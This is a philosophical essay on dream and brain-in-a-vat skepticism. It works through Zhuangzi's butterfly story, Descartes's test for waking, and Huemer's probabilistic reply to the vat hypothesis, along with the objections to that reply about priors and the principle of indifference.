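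The puzzle that modern readers see may also come partly from translation. Herbert Giles's nineteenth-century English version, which Martin Buber used for his popular German one, turns the story into a first-person memory: "Now I do not know whether I was then a man." Jordan's version is in the first person too. The Chinese has no "I" or "now," and it keeps calling Zhou by name. Giles's "I" makes the story about a single person who lives through both episodes, remembers the dream and wonders which of the two he really is. Giles also translates the closing phrase as "Metempsychosis," the passage of a soul from one body to another, which again implies a single self throughout.

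Without this "I," the butterfly and Zhou are easier to see as two separate phases, each complete while it lasts. Guo Xiang's commentary comes close to this. Haverford College's *zhuangzis butterfly dream* (2016) quotes Brook Ziporyn's translation, in which Guo compares dreaming and waking to death and life. He says the butterfly could flutter about happily because such distinctions are fixed at each moment, not because there is no distinction. On this view, Zhou has no more reason to worry about death than the butterfly had to worry about Zhou.

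However, Giles's translation can't be the source of the whole puzzle. The Chinese text contains the words "did not know," followed by the two alternatives, and Watson and Graham, who both translate in the third person, keep the question. Perhaps no reading fits everything. Schwitzgebel (2016) maintains in *Death, Self, and Oneness in the Incomprehensible Zhuangzi* that the Inner Chapters as a whole defy interpretation.

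None of these interpreters thinks Zhuangzi was asking which of the two answers is more probable. The Stanford entry says explicitly that his skepticism does not rest on any theory about the probability of error. Rovelli and Wolpert put the story to a modern use by having it illustrate the difference between what we cannot exclude and what is likely. To apply their distinction, we must first separate three hypotheses the story brings to mind: that I am dreaming now, that my whole life is a dream, and that a butterfly is dreaming me.

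### "I am dreaming now"

*Dreaming, Philosophical Issues* suggests that dreams are a particularly worrying basis for skepticism because people dream regularly, whereas no one has ever encountered a brain in a vat.

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone is ever deceived *during* a dream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) describes Norman Malcolm's argument from the 1950s that sound sleep excludes every conscious state, so dreams in sound sleep cannot be experiences. Daniel Dennett later imagined that a dream might enter memory all at once at the moment of waking, like a cassette with the story already recorded. A nineteenth-century anecdote makes this idea less strange. A man named Maury had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine, and he woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If all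 dreams were inserted into memory this way on waking, I could remember having dreamed, but I could never be dreaming now.

Sleep laboratories have since produced good evidence against this. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can signal this to experimenters by moving their eyes in a prearranged pattern, such as right-left-right-left, and some have responded to sounds while asleep. Experimenters have also used the signals to time actions in dreams, and some take slightly longer than in waking life. Other evidence about dreams comes from what people say when they wake, and Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, argues that philosophical doubts about trusting such reports all fail. So dreams happen during sleep and take time, and I could be having one now.

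I can estimate the probability that I am dreaming, before considering what my present experience is like, from how much time people spend dreaming. The Stanford entry on dreaming cites a review from 2000 in which people reported dreams after 81.9% of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and brain activity resembling that of waking life, and after 43% of awakenings from other sleep. Suppose someone sleeps eight hours a night, two of them in REM sleep, and dreams for those same percentages of each stage. They would dream for about 1.6 hours in REM sleep and 2.6 hours in other sleep, and be awake for 16 hours. The odds of dreaming rather than being awake are then roughly 1 to 10 if we count only dreams in REM sleep, and about 1 to 4 if we count all dreams. This estimate is crude because a report on waking doesn't show how long the dream lasted, but the prior probability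 is clearly not tiny.

At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes returned to the doubt about dreaming he had raised at the beginning and proposed a test for telling dreams from waking life. He observed that memory rarely connects dreams with the rest of life, and that people in dreams appear and vanish without explanation. He was sure he was awake when he could tell where things came from, where they were and when he saw them, and could connect what he perceived with the rest of his life without a break.

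Research on how bizarre dreams are gives this some support, although there is disagreement about whether dreams are typically bizarre. The philosopher Grundmann, drawing on dream research, has proposed instead that if I notice I can reflect critically, I have good reason to think I am awake.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that one moment of experience in ten belongs to a dream, so the prior odds of dreaming are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 95% of waking experience seems to connect smoothly with the rest of life, and that 5% of dreaming experience does. My present experience seems to connect in this way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19, and the posterior odds are:

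(1 / 9) × (1 / 19) = 1 / 171

Because this moment seems to connect with the rest of my life, the probability that I am dreaming falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Of 1,000 moments, 900 would be waking and 100 dreaming. About 855 of the waking moments would seem connected to the rest of my life, but only 5 of the dreaming ones would. If the prior odds of dreaming were 1 to 4 instead, the posterior odds would be 1 to 76, or about 1.3%.

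The test can also favor dreaming. Of the moments that do not seem to connect, 95 are dreaming and 45 are waking. If I find myself on a train with my late grandmother and have no idea how I got there, the probability that I am dreaming is about 68%. The hypothesis that I am dreaming now is therefore not data-independent, since experience can raise or lower its probability a great deal.

Thomas Hobbes objected to Descartes that someone might merely dream of passing the test. The speaker in the *Zhuangzi* had a similar thought when he described people interpreting a dream inside a dream. But the 5% in the example already includes such cases, because it is the share of dreaming experience that *seems* to connect with the rest of life. If 5% is too low and the true figure is 50%, the probability that I am dreaming would be 5.5%. If dreamers always seemed to pass, it would be 10.5%, which is about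 where we started. Hobbes was right that passing the test doesn't make it certain that I am awake, but his objection doesn't show that I am probably dreaming.

A more serious objection is that dreams can distort memory. I judge whether an experience is strange by comparing it with what I remember of ordinary life, so I might see nothing odd about a talking horse because I have forgotten that horses don't talk. If this only makes dreamers pass the test more often, the calculation above still covers it. But a skeptic can go further and say that I may have dreamed the sleep laboratories, and with them all my figures about dreams. That would also undermine the skeptic's best argument. We gave the dream hypothesis a substantial prior because we know that people go to bed, dream and wake up. If I can't rely on any of that, I have no reason to think that one moment in ten belongs to a dream.

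The right figures also vary from person to person. People with narcolepsy often confuse dreams with reality, and may believe for days or weeks that something they dreamed really happened, sometimes with legal consequences. A figure of 5% may be much too low for them.

Zhou could apply Descartes's test. As a butterfly, he knew nothing of Zhou, and the story mentions no earlier life as a butterfly. If he wakes in his own bed and remembers both yesterday and the dream, his present experience connects with much more than the butterfly's did. It is therefore more likely that Zhou dreamed he was a butterfly than that a butterfly is dreaming it is Zhou, at least if he is choosing between an ordinary dream and ordinary waking life.

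### "My whole life is a dream"

The speech about the great awakening concerns a much larger dream, one that includes Confucius, the speaker and everyone he might talk to. The odds of 1 to 9 are no use here, because they came from comparing the hours people spend dreaming with the hours they spend awake. If my whole life is a dream, I have never been awake. No one can count how many lives are dreams, either.

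Repeated tests would give strong evidence against this hypothesis if the dream were like the ones we know. In the example, an experience that connects smoothly with the rest of life is 19 times as probable in waking life as in a dream. Suppose I test one moment a day for ten days, every moment connects smoothly, and the results are independent. Together they would count against an ordinary dream by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion.

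A skeptic has to stipulate a dream unlike any known dream, one as detailed, continuous and orderly as a real life. The likelihoods are then equal, as they were for the demon. Descartes's test is useless here, because an experience can connect with the rest of my life if that is part of the same dream.

The word "dream" could have a meaning even if nobody had ever been awake, although Allinson's complaint that we need a real difference before we can ask about it suggests something like the opposite. People in a lifelong dream could still go to bed, have shorter, wilder dreams, and wake from them into the long one. They would learn the word from these shorter dreams and could then wonder whether the rest of their life was something similar.

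The hypothesis makes sense, but a dream that lasts a lifetime would be very little like an ordinary one. Ordinary dreams are common, short and often muddled, and they happen to people who spend much of the day awake. A lifelong dream has none of these features. Our familiarity with dreams may make the hypothesis seem less far-fetched than Descartes's demon, but the frequency of ordinary dreams gives no reason to assign it a higher prior, and we have only the prior to judge it by.

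### "A butterfly is dreaming me"

If a butterfly has been dreaming me all my life, then my whole life is a dream. But my life could also be a dream if the dreamer were a person, another animal or something nobody has thought of. The butterfly hypothesis therefore can't be more probable than the hypothesis that my life is a dream, and it is much less probable if we have no reason to single out butterflies.

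What we know about butterflies also counts heavily against the hypothesis that I am a butterfly dreaming of being human. Butterflies have tiny brains and no language, and we have no evidence that one could dream of doing long division or reading Descartes. Most adult butterflies live for only a few weeks, but I remember decades. If butterflies dreamed at roughly the speed measured in human dreams, one would not live long enough to dream even my childhood.

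The skeptic will reply that I learned all this about butterflies in the dream, and that real butterflies may have large brains and live for a thousand years. Or perhaps the butterfly fell asleep a minute ago and my decades of memories arrived all at once, as on Dennett's cassette. These replies protect the hypothesis from everything I know about butterflies, but they also leave no reason to call the dreamer a butterfly. If the dreamer need not have a butterfly's brain or lifespan, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that something is dreaming me. It may not even be about butterflies outside the dream, since, by Putnam's argument about the word "tiger," a lifelong dreamer's word "butterfly" might refer only to the butterflies in the dream.

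Given what we know about butterflies, the hypothesis is extremely improbable. The skeptic can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting that knowledge, which leaves the hypothesis that my whole life is a dream, plus an unsupported guess that a butterfly is having it.

### If I woke up as a butterfly

Suppose that tomorrow I find myself on a flower, with wings and a memory of having been human. Would this be evidence that a butterfly had been dreaming me? A single morning would be weak evidence, because people can dream of being butterflies, as Zhuang Zhou did. But suppose it went on. Say that I began with odds of one to a billion against the butterfly, and that each day on the meadow was as continuous and orderly as my human life used to be. If each such day is 19 times as probable on the hypothesis that I have woken up as on the hypothesis that I am a person having a dream, and the days are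 independent, then after eight days the odds are about 17 to 1 in favor of the butterfly. (A creature that could work this out would be very unlike any known butterfly, which is a reason to consider other explanations, such as a long delirium.)

So a dream from which I might wake is not strictly data-independent. If waking up would raise the probability of the hypothesis, then not waking up must lower it, at least a little. If I were in the great dream and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking on any given day, my chance of getting through thirty years without waking would be about 1 in 57,000. On the real-world hypothesis there is no great dream to wake from, so thirty years without waking are what we would expect, and they reduce the odds of the dream by a factor of about 57,000.

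The skeptic can avoid this by making the awakening rarer. If the chance of waking is one in a trillion per day, thirty years without waking barely count against the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is completely independent of the data only if the dreamer never wakes and my experience is exactly what a real life would have given me. The version in the *Zhuangzi* doesn't meet the first condition, because the speaker promises that we will someday wake and know that we were dreaming.

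Even that promise can't be tested if the ultimate awakening is death, a suggestion of Lee's that Allinson reports and disputes. I would get the evidence only when I died, and nothing before then could change the odds for me or for anyone else still alive.

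## The brain in a vat, and whether experience counts against it

In the usual vat story, as in the story of a lifelong dream, the skeptic makes the likelihoods equal by stipulating that experience is exactly what a real life would have provided. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that a vat hypothesis without this stipulation makes our experience very improbable, while one that includes it was itself very improbable before we had any experience.

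Huemer is not arguing with everyone who calls themselves a skeptic. He grants that there is some probability that he is a brain in a vat, and says that this is boring, because practically everything has some probability. His opponent makes a stronger claim, that our beliefs about the external world are not even justified. He reconstructs the opponent's argument roughly as follows:

1. I am justified in believing the real-world hypothesis only if I am justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis.
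2. I am justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis only if I have an a priori reason to reject it (one that does not depend on experience) or my experience is evidence against it.
3. I have no a priori reason to reject it.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that my experience would be just as it is.
5. If a hypothesis predicts some evidence, that evidence does not count against it.
6. So my experience is not evidence against the vat hypothesis.
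7. So I am not justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis.
8. So I am not justified in believing the real-world hypothesis.

Huemer's reply depends on what the vat hypothesis includes. The broad vat hypothesis is that I am a brain in a vat and that scientists are using a computer to give me experiences of some kind. The narrow vat hypothesis adds that these experiences are like those of a normal human being. Huemer denies premise 4 if the skeptic means the broad hypothesis, because that hypothesis does not predict experiences like ours. He denies premise 3 if the skeptic means the narrow hypothesis, because we have an a priori reason to think that hypothesis improbable.

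### What a vat would probably be like

The probabilities of all the experiences I might have in a vat must add up to 1. If a vat could produce almost any experience, each kind of experience has only a small probability.

Huemer illustrates this with a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. He programmed a computer to give every pixel a random color from about 16.7 million possibilities. The number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and one of them looks just like a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. But all 200 images he generated looked like static. When he played them as a slide show at ten images per second, he could tell that the picture was changing but could not recognize an image when it repeated.

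Random pixels hardly ever form a picture because so many of them would have to match. Suppose we want only a vaguely blue sky, with bluish pixels filling the top half of the screen, and a third of all colors count as bluish. If the top half has 500,000 pixels, the probability is 1/3 multiplied by itself 500,000 times, which is a decimal with more than 238,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

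Huemer thinks nearly all possible sequences of experience would be meaningless, like random patterns on a screen. He then applies the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. If every sequence the computer could produce is equally probable, a brain in a vat would almost certainly experience something like static.

This version of the argument is easy to resist. A television can display any pattern of pixels, but we don't expect random ones because people choose what to broadcast. Likewise, scientists who wanted to give a brain coherent experiences would do so, however rare those are among all possible experiences. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider the scientists. He had already argued in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) that we should, where we can, apply indifference to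 the things that do the explaining. He also pointed out there that if all sequences of observations are equally probable, earlier observations give us no evidence about later ones. Someone who reasoned this way about experience would expect the next second to be incoherent even after a lifetime of coherent experience.

The scientists might want to give the brain as much pleasure as possible, or only the sensation of purple. They might be making a comedy or a work of art, or trying to improve the brain's moral character. Huemer thinks many such purposes make more sense than perfectly simulating a bland life in the early twenty-first century. Even scientists who wanted to do that might fail. Their hardware might break down now and then, or the brain might notice delays while the computer caught up, or reach a part of the simulated world that nobody had filled in yet. Huemer remarks that he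 can't write a hundred lines of code without a bug, and this program could never show one, despite being vastly more complicated than any we know of.

He does not put a number on this. Suppose, for illustration, that one team in ten would want to simulate an ordinary life, one in ten would have good enough equipment, and one in ten would have good enough programmers. If these are independent, the probability that a brain in a vat has experiences like ours is 1 in 1,000.

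But they are probably not independent. Scientists who wanted a perfect simulation would presumably keep working on the equipment and the program, and anyone who can keep a brain alive in a tank and wire it to a computer is already very capable. If half the teams that wanted a perfect simulation made one, the probability would be 1 in 20.

Considering the scientists also changes what counts as evidence. Random pixels almost never look like anything, but a comedy would be perfectly coherent. The ordinariness of our lives counts against most of the purposes on Huemer's list, and the lack of noticeable failures counts against poor equipment. (We might not notice a completely regular fault, since a brain that had known nothing else would take it for a law of nature.) In the calculations below, "coherent experience" means an ordinary life among lasting objects, with no visible faults.

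### Why the narrow hypothesis gains nothing

A skeptic can raise the likelihood by adding to the hypothesis. They can say that the brain's experiences are coherent, or describe those experiences in full, down to the yellow tablecloth in front of Huemer. They can also specify scientists with perfect skills who decided to simulate exactly this kind of life. Huemer thinks these additions just move the problem somewhere else.

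Take the simplest addition, that experience is coherent. The narrow hypothesis is then that the broad hypothesis is true *and* experience is coherent, so its prior is:

P(narrow vat) = P(broad vat) × P(coherent experience | broad vat)

The last term is the same low likelihood that the skeptic wanted to get rid of, and it now lowers the prior.

Suppose that the broad vat hypothesis and a broad real-world hypothesis each have a prior of 0.5. Suppose also that the probability of coherent experience is 0.001 in a vat and 0.5 in a real world. We can compare the two broad hypotheses, or we can add coherent experience to both and compare the narrow ones:

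| | Broad hypotheses | Narrow hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of the real world | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Prior of the vat | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 |
| Likelihood of the real world | 0.5 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the vat | 0.001 | 1 |
| Posterior odds | (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.5 / 0.001) = 500 to 1 | (0.25 / 0.0005) × (1 / 1) = 500 to 1 |

An example with 2,000 equally probable cases, 1,000 vats and 1,000 real worlds, shows why the results agree. Experience is coherent in one of the vats and 500 of the real worlds. If we start with the broad hypotheses, our coherent experience rules out the other 1,499 cases. If we start with the narrow ones, we exclude those cases from the beginning. Either way, 501 cases remain and one of them is a vat, so the probability of being in a vat is about 0.2%.

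The method can also give shorter odds. If coherent experience had a probability of 1 in 20 in a vat, the odds would be only 10 to 1 in favor of the real world, and the probability of being in a vat would be about 9%.

Whether experience counts against the vat therefore depends on which hypothesis we mean. In the example, coherent experience lowers the probability of the broad vat hypothesis from 50% to 0.2% but raises that of the narrow one from 0.05% to 0.2%. The narrow hypothesis becomes more probable because coherent experience rules out incoherent lives, and the narrow hypothesis includes none.

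Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, gives a proof that implies this will always happen. Let S be a skeptical hypothesis that someone has designed to entail all their evidence, and let E be any part of that evidence. Since S entails E, the probability that both are true is just P(S), so:

P(S | E) = P(S) / P(E)

If E was not certain beforehand, P(E) is less than 1, so dividing P(S) by P(E) gives a result greater than P(S). So if we update our probabilities in the standard way, nothing we experience can give us reason to think S is false. Weatherson suspects that we should give up the idea that all updating works this way. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer keeps the standard rule and concludes that our reason for rejecting the narrow vat hypothesis must be a priori. He observes that the narrow vat and real-world hypotheses make the same predictions, yet we would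 think someone insane for believing in the vat.

### Whether the real world does any better

The figure of 0.5 for coherent experience in a real world may seem too high. A being with reliable senses might live on Mars or in the twenty-sixth century, or it might be an octopus, so the exact life I have had is very improbable on the broad real-world hypothesis. Huemer replies that it is also very improbable on any other hypothesis that isn't extremely detailed, including the broad vat hypothesis. Suppose that, among all coherent lives, mine has a probability of one in a trillion both in a real world and in a vat. Both likelihoods are then a trillion times smaller, but their ratio is still 500. A detail can change the ratio only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, and a yellow tablecloth is equally probable on both.

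A more awkward objection is that reliable senses do not guarantee coherent experience. If the physical world changed constantly and at random, someone who perceived it accurately would experience meaningless noise. Huemer concedes this. To predict coherent experience, he has to add to the real-world hypothesis that the world contains lasting physical objects that obey consistent laws, and by his own reasoning this addition must lower the hypothesis's prior probability.

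He replies that the vat hypothesis already includes the same assumption, since it needs a brain, a tank, a computer and a team of scientists, all of them lasting physical objects that behave regularly. But the assumption gives me much less reason to expect coherent experience under the vat hypothesis. If I perceive lasting objects, my experience should be coherent, whereas scientists who control my experience could make it almost anything.

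This is a good answer to the vat, but it works less well against Descartes's demon, who could deceive me even if there were no physical world at all. Assuming lasting objects lowers the prior of the real world but not that of the demon hypothesis, which doesn't include them. If coherent experience were no more probable with a demon than in a vat, but an orderly physical world had a prior only one five-hundredth as high as the demon's, the real world would have no advantage left.

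Huemer says every skeptical scenario shares the vat's flaw, because whatever happens, I can say that God willed me to experience it or that I am having an unusually vivid and coherent dream. This is a reason to think coherent experience is improbable if a demon is deceiving me, but it does not show how the demon's prior probability compares with that of a lawful universe.

Huemer also considers what I should expect to happen next. If my senses are reliable, the table in front of me will probably keep its color and hold up a glass. If a deceiver produces my experience of the table, the deceiver could end either regularity at any time. Each uneventful day therefore counts a little against the broad hypothesis, much as each day without waking counted against the great dream.

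### Caplan's question

In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan ran an online book club on Huemer's textbook *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, which contains a shorter version of the argument. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club, Part 2*, Caplan asked why we should compare the real-world hypothesis with a generic brain-in-a-vat scenario rather than with the hypothesis that we live in a simulation modeled on a real world. He admitted that this alternative sounds ad hoc, but pointed out that people are already trying to simulate the real world with virtual reality.

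Huemer replied that there is "no free lunch." We can always add an assumption that makes the evidence certain, but this lowers the prior by at least the factor by which it raises the likelihood. Let B be the broad vat hypothesis, E the evidence, and A the added assumption. Given B, A guarantees E, so P(A | B) cannot be greater than P(E | B). Adding A therefore divides the prior by 1 / P(A | B), which is at least as large as 1 / P(E | B), the factor by which it multiplies the likelihood.

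In the example, adding coherent experience to the vat hypothesis reduced its prior to 0.0005. Caplan's hypothesis adds that the experience is modeled on a real world outside the vat. If that is true of half the vats with coherent experience, his hypothesis has a prior of 0.00025, and the odds against it are 1,000 to 1 instead of 500 to 1.

Huemer argued that "a simulation of the real world" is a comparatively specific assumption, though it doesn't sound like one. The simulation must have no glitches or delays that would give it away, and its makers must have chosen to imitate ordinary life in a society much less advanced than their own. He added that if our lives maximized enjoyment, or beauty for observers, we would have some evidence that we were in a vat. Experience could therefore count for the broad vat hypothesis as well as against it, so the hypothesis is not data-independent.

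In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value: Rejoinder to Huemer*, Caplan agreed that the added assumption lowers the prior, but he asked why that makes it *low*. He noted that in fiction, brains in vats are used mainly for simulating reality. He thought that everything still depended on the real world having a high prior relative to all the alternatives.

In his last comments on the subject, Huemer said that the simulations in films such as *The Matrix* are perfect because that makes for a good story, not because anyone with a vat would be likely to produce a perfect one. He is surely right. He also repeated that his conclusion follows if the generic brain-in-a-vat hypothesis and the real-world hypothesis have comparable prior probabilities.

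Huemer's argument needs only that the broad vat hypothesis does not start out vastly more probable than the real-world hypothesis. He thinks it does not, because the two are about equally simple and general, and the real-world hypothesis is, if anything, more intuitive. The real-world hypothesis does not need a high prior, and in the 2016 paper Huemer says he has very little idea what its prior is. But Caplan is right that the argument needs a comparison of priors. If the broad vat hypothesis had started out 500 times as probable, coherent experience would only have made the odds even.

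### What unknown scientists would want

Huemer's low likelihood rests on a view about what scientists with a vat would want and what mistakes they would make. Part of this view seems to come from experience, since we expect bugs because we have seen so many. Caplan's remark about virtual reality also comes from experience. But if I am in a vat, everything I know about programmers is part of the simulation, and the people outside may be nothing like them.

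In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz claims, much as Huemer does, that most programs that simulate a person would generate much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours. He considers the objection that the people running the simulation would want it to be rich and coherent. He replies that there may be nobody running it, and that even if there is, he doesn't see what entitles us to any a priori views about their aims.

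If we take this seriously, we can't assume that the scientists want to imitate ordinary life, but we also can't call that a strange aim, as Huemer does. We could still divide the probability equally among their possible aims, but the result would depend on how we listed them, which is a well-known problem with the principle of indifference. Huemer names eight purposes, one of which is imitating an ordinary life. We could instead list only two, "imitate an ordinary life" and "do something else." If every team that tried to imitate an ordinary life succeeded, this shorter list would give coherent experience a probability of 0.5 in a vat, the same figure as for the real world, so experience would favor neither hypothesis.

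Huemer does not claim a complete rule for choosing between such lists. He thinks his own is natural enough, and that a skeptic who prefers another has to produce and defend it. The two-item list is a poor candidate because it puts every other possible aim under "something else." It would also give a comedy a probability of one half if we had mentioned comedy first.

Perhaps nobody can say how probable our experience would be if we were brains in vats. Huemer could then no longer claim that the likelihood is low, but the skeptic would also lose premise 4, because saying that a vat would give us experiences like ours is also a claim about the scientists. The skeptic can avoid this problem by stipulating what the scientists want. But that is the narrow hypothesis, and to defend premise 3 the skeptic would then have to show that we have no a priori reason to think such scientists improbable.

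### What a skeptic can still deny

Premise 3 looks much stronger to someone who thinks there are no a priori probabilities. Huemer acknowledges that many philosophers think this, including many who are not skeptics about the external world. On their view, someone who had never seen a coin would have no idea how likely it was to land heads. Huemer presents his main argument as conditional, a strong reply to skepticism *if* we can know some probabilities a priori.

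Huemer argues that some judgments of probability must be a priori. Nobody sees or hears a probability, so if we learn from experience that a coin is fair, we must infer it from something like a record of tosses. The record at most makes it probable that the coin is fair, and we need some reason to think that it does. If that reason came from other observations, we would need a further reason to rely on those, and so on without end. A skeptic can accept this argument and still doubt that we have any a priori insight into what happens in vats.

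In the comments on Huemer's reply to Caplan, a reader named Benjamin objected that all the probabilities in the argument, both likelihoods and priors, are made up. The 0.5 and 0.001 used above certainly are. Huemer's paper offers an answer to doubts of this kind. If we can't tell how probable the real world is, it follows only that we don't know *whether* our belief in it is justified, not that the real world is improbable or the belief unjustified. Huemer counts this as a different kind of skepticism from the one he set out to refute, though some people may find it nearly as disturbing.

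It can also seem dogmatic to give any hypothesis about the world a very low probability before looking. Berry discusses this feeling in *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, using the hypothesis that everything beyond a certain distance from me is pea soup, which forms itself into ordinary objects around me as I move. Berry replies that any consistent set of priors must include some very low ones, because there are so many incompatible ways the world could be, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, as with the possible dates for its beginning.

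Skeptics who reason with probabilities therefore can't object to low priors as such, but they can still object to assigning one to the pea soup hypothesis or the vat hypothesis. Berry thinks we may assign these hypotheses low priors even if no deep principle explains why they deserve them and others don't.

Besides disputing the probabilities, a skeptic can return to the lottery example and argue that a low probability alone does not justify rejecting a hypothesis.

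A skeptic could give up the vat and look for a hypothesis without its weakness. The new hypothesis would need a source of experience very different from the one we believe in, but one that could produce experiences like ours and not much else. Huemer says that we would probably take such a hypothesis seriously, but as a new theory about the nature of reality. He compares it with Copernicus's theory that the earth and the planets orbit the sun, which also contradicted what everyone seemed to see. Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction among the stars, and Copernicus explained this by the different speeds at which Mars and the earth go around the sun. The same explanation would not have worked for just any motion, and if Mars had never appeared to reverse, that would have counted against the theory.

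## Whether a prior can decide when evidence cannot

Copernicus's theory might have failed if Mars had moved differently, but a person's experience can't refute a skeptical hypothesis built to entail all of it. *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism* (Bradley 2021) defines the real-world hypothesis to match, so that both hypotheses entail the person's total evidence. The odds between them therefore remain the prior odds, and Huemer's argument about the vat counts only as a reason to give the skeptical hypothesis a low prior.

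Ordinary predictions depend on priors in the same way. *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008) compares two hypotheses on which history has gone just as we think, but which differ on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everything observed so far is equally probable on both, so anyone who expects a sunrise must hold that the hypothesis with the sunrise was more probable before any evidence came in. Nearly everyone has priors like this, but it is hard to say what makes them the right ones.

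### Equal shares

One answer is to use the principle of indifference and divide the probability equally among the hypotheses. This seems to assume nothing, and it works well in simple cases. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. With no further evidence, it would be irrational to be confident that the gardener did it.

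The problem is that there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities, as with the list of the scientists' purposes. Huemer gives the example of someone who takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. How likely is it that the trip took less than an hour and a half? Half of the possible times are below ninety minutes, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But we could also consider the traveler's speed, which was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. To finish in less than ninety minutes, they had to go faster than 66⅔ miles per hour, and two-thirds of the possible speeds are above that, so the answer now seems to be 2/3.

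Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct because the speed explains how long the trip took, not the other way round. He also points out that some uses of the principle can be right even if others are wrong, just as we can recognize many cases of knowledge without a definition that gets every case right.

Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, explains this rule with another of Huemer's examples. Someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green ones, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat on and off as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat the three colors as equally likely. The marble's color explains the lamp's state, so the rule gives 1/3, which seems right. Smithson is less sure what the rule implies about a factory that makes cubes with sides up to a foot long.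 The probability that a cube's sides are under six inches is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/4 if we treat all face areas as equally likely, and it is not obvious that either length or area explains the other.

The rule doesn't help with Descartes's demon either. A demon would explain my experience and so would a real world, but neither would explain the other, so there is no deeper level at which to divide the probability. If I count hypotheses instead, the real world gets a probability of 1/2 against the demon, 1/3 if I add the vat and 1/4 if I also add the lifelong dream.

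Dividing probability equally among the possibilities can also make it impossible to learn from experience. Schwarz supposes that there are 1,000 ravens in the world and that we have seen 100 of them, all black. If every raven is either black or white, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to color the rest, and only one of them makes all the ravens black. If each coloring is equally probable, the probability that all ravens are black is about 10⁻²⁷¹. The next raven is then as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have seen.

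Huemer avoids this result by applying indifference to whatever produces the observations. Suppose a physical process always gives either A or B, with a fixed but unknown chance of giving A. If every value of that chance is equally probable, then after 98 A's in a row the probability of another A is 99/100. Smithson objects that the skeptic has no reason to grant a fixed chance. Perhaps the chance was fixed up to the ninety-eighth trial and is zero from now on. The 98 A's are just as probable on this hypothesis as on the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed forever. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, they still are, and the probability of another A is half of 99%, or 49.5%. Smithson concludes that the principle of indifference, if anything, supports the skeptic.

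A natural reply is that Smithson's rival hypothesis is one of very many. The chance could have dropped after the fifth trial or the five-thousandth, and to a third instead of zero. A hypothesis that puts the change immediately after our last observation should share probability with all the others. But this is a reason to give the two hypotheses unequal priors, so counting them can't be enough.

### Fewer layers of deception

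Most people would say the fixed chance is simpler. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) considers why simpler theories might deserve more belief. Two of the arguments he discusses concern priors.

One of them starts from the observation that there is a simplest theory of any phenomenon but no most complex one. A theory can't posit fewer than zero entities, but however many it posits, another theory could posit one more. So there are infinitely many levels of complexity and, like the possible dates for the beginning of the world, they can't all have probabilities above some fixed positive minimum. Their probabilities could instead keep shrinking, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

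The mathematics requires only that the probabilities approach zero in the long run, so the third level could still be the most probable. Huemer replies that anyone who put a peak there would have to explain what makes the third level special, and that a steady decline is therefore more natural.

This argument needs an endless series of theories, each with more of the same thing than the one before. The real world and the vat do not obviously form such a series, but Bradley constructs one by nesting deceptions. Suppose scientists simulate a world full of deceived people, who build computers and simulate a world of their own, and so on. Dreamers can likewise dream inside dreams, and the demon who deceives me may be the victim of a greater demon. Bradley assigns complexity level 1 to a world with no simulations, level 2 to a world with one layer of simulation, level 3 to a world with two layers,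 and so on. If the prior falls with each level, the world without deception is more probable than a world with any particular number of layers of deception.

It may still be less probable than all the others combined. The table shows three ways in which the priors could fall:

| Each level's prior, compared with the level before | No layers | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | All worlds with layers |
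|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Smaller by a tenth | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 | 0.9 |
| One tenth as large | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.1 |

In general, if each level is *r* times as probable as the one before, the world without layers has a prior of 1 − *r* and all the other worlds together have a prior of *r*. The argument tells us that *r* is less than 1, but nothing more. (These totals count every world with a simulation in it as a win for the skeptic. That is a little generous, since I could be one of the people outside the simulation.)

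Bradley expects the worlds with layers to be more probable in total than the world without them. He suggests that the drop in probability from the first level to the second is probably tiny because there are infinitely many levels. But the halving prior also covers infinitely many levels, and its first drop is large. I don't see that the argument favors either side here, so I don't think it defeats the skeptic.

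### Many versions, each improbable

Huemer's other argument is that each simple theory can be more probable than each complex one even if the world is no more likely to be simple than complex, because there are fewer simple theories. Suppose that a simple world and a complex world are equally probable, and that there are three simple theories and five complex ones. Dividing each probability of 1/2 equally gives each simple theory 1/6 and each complex theory 1/10. Each simple theory could still be more probable even if the world were more likely to be complex. If the simple theories have a total probability of 0.4 and the complex ones 0.6, each simple theory gets about 0.13 and each complex one 0.12.

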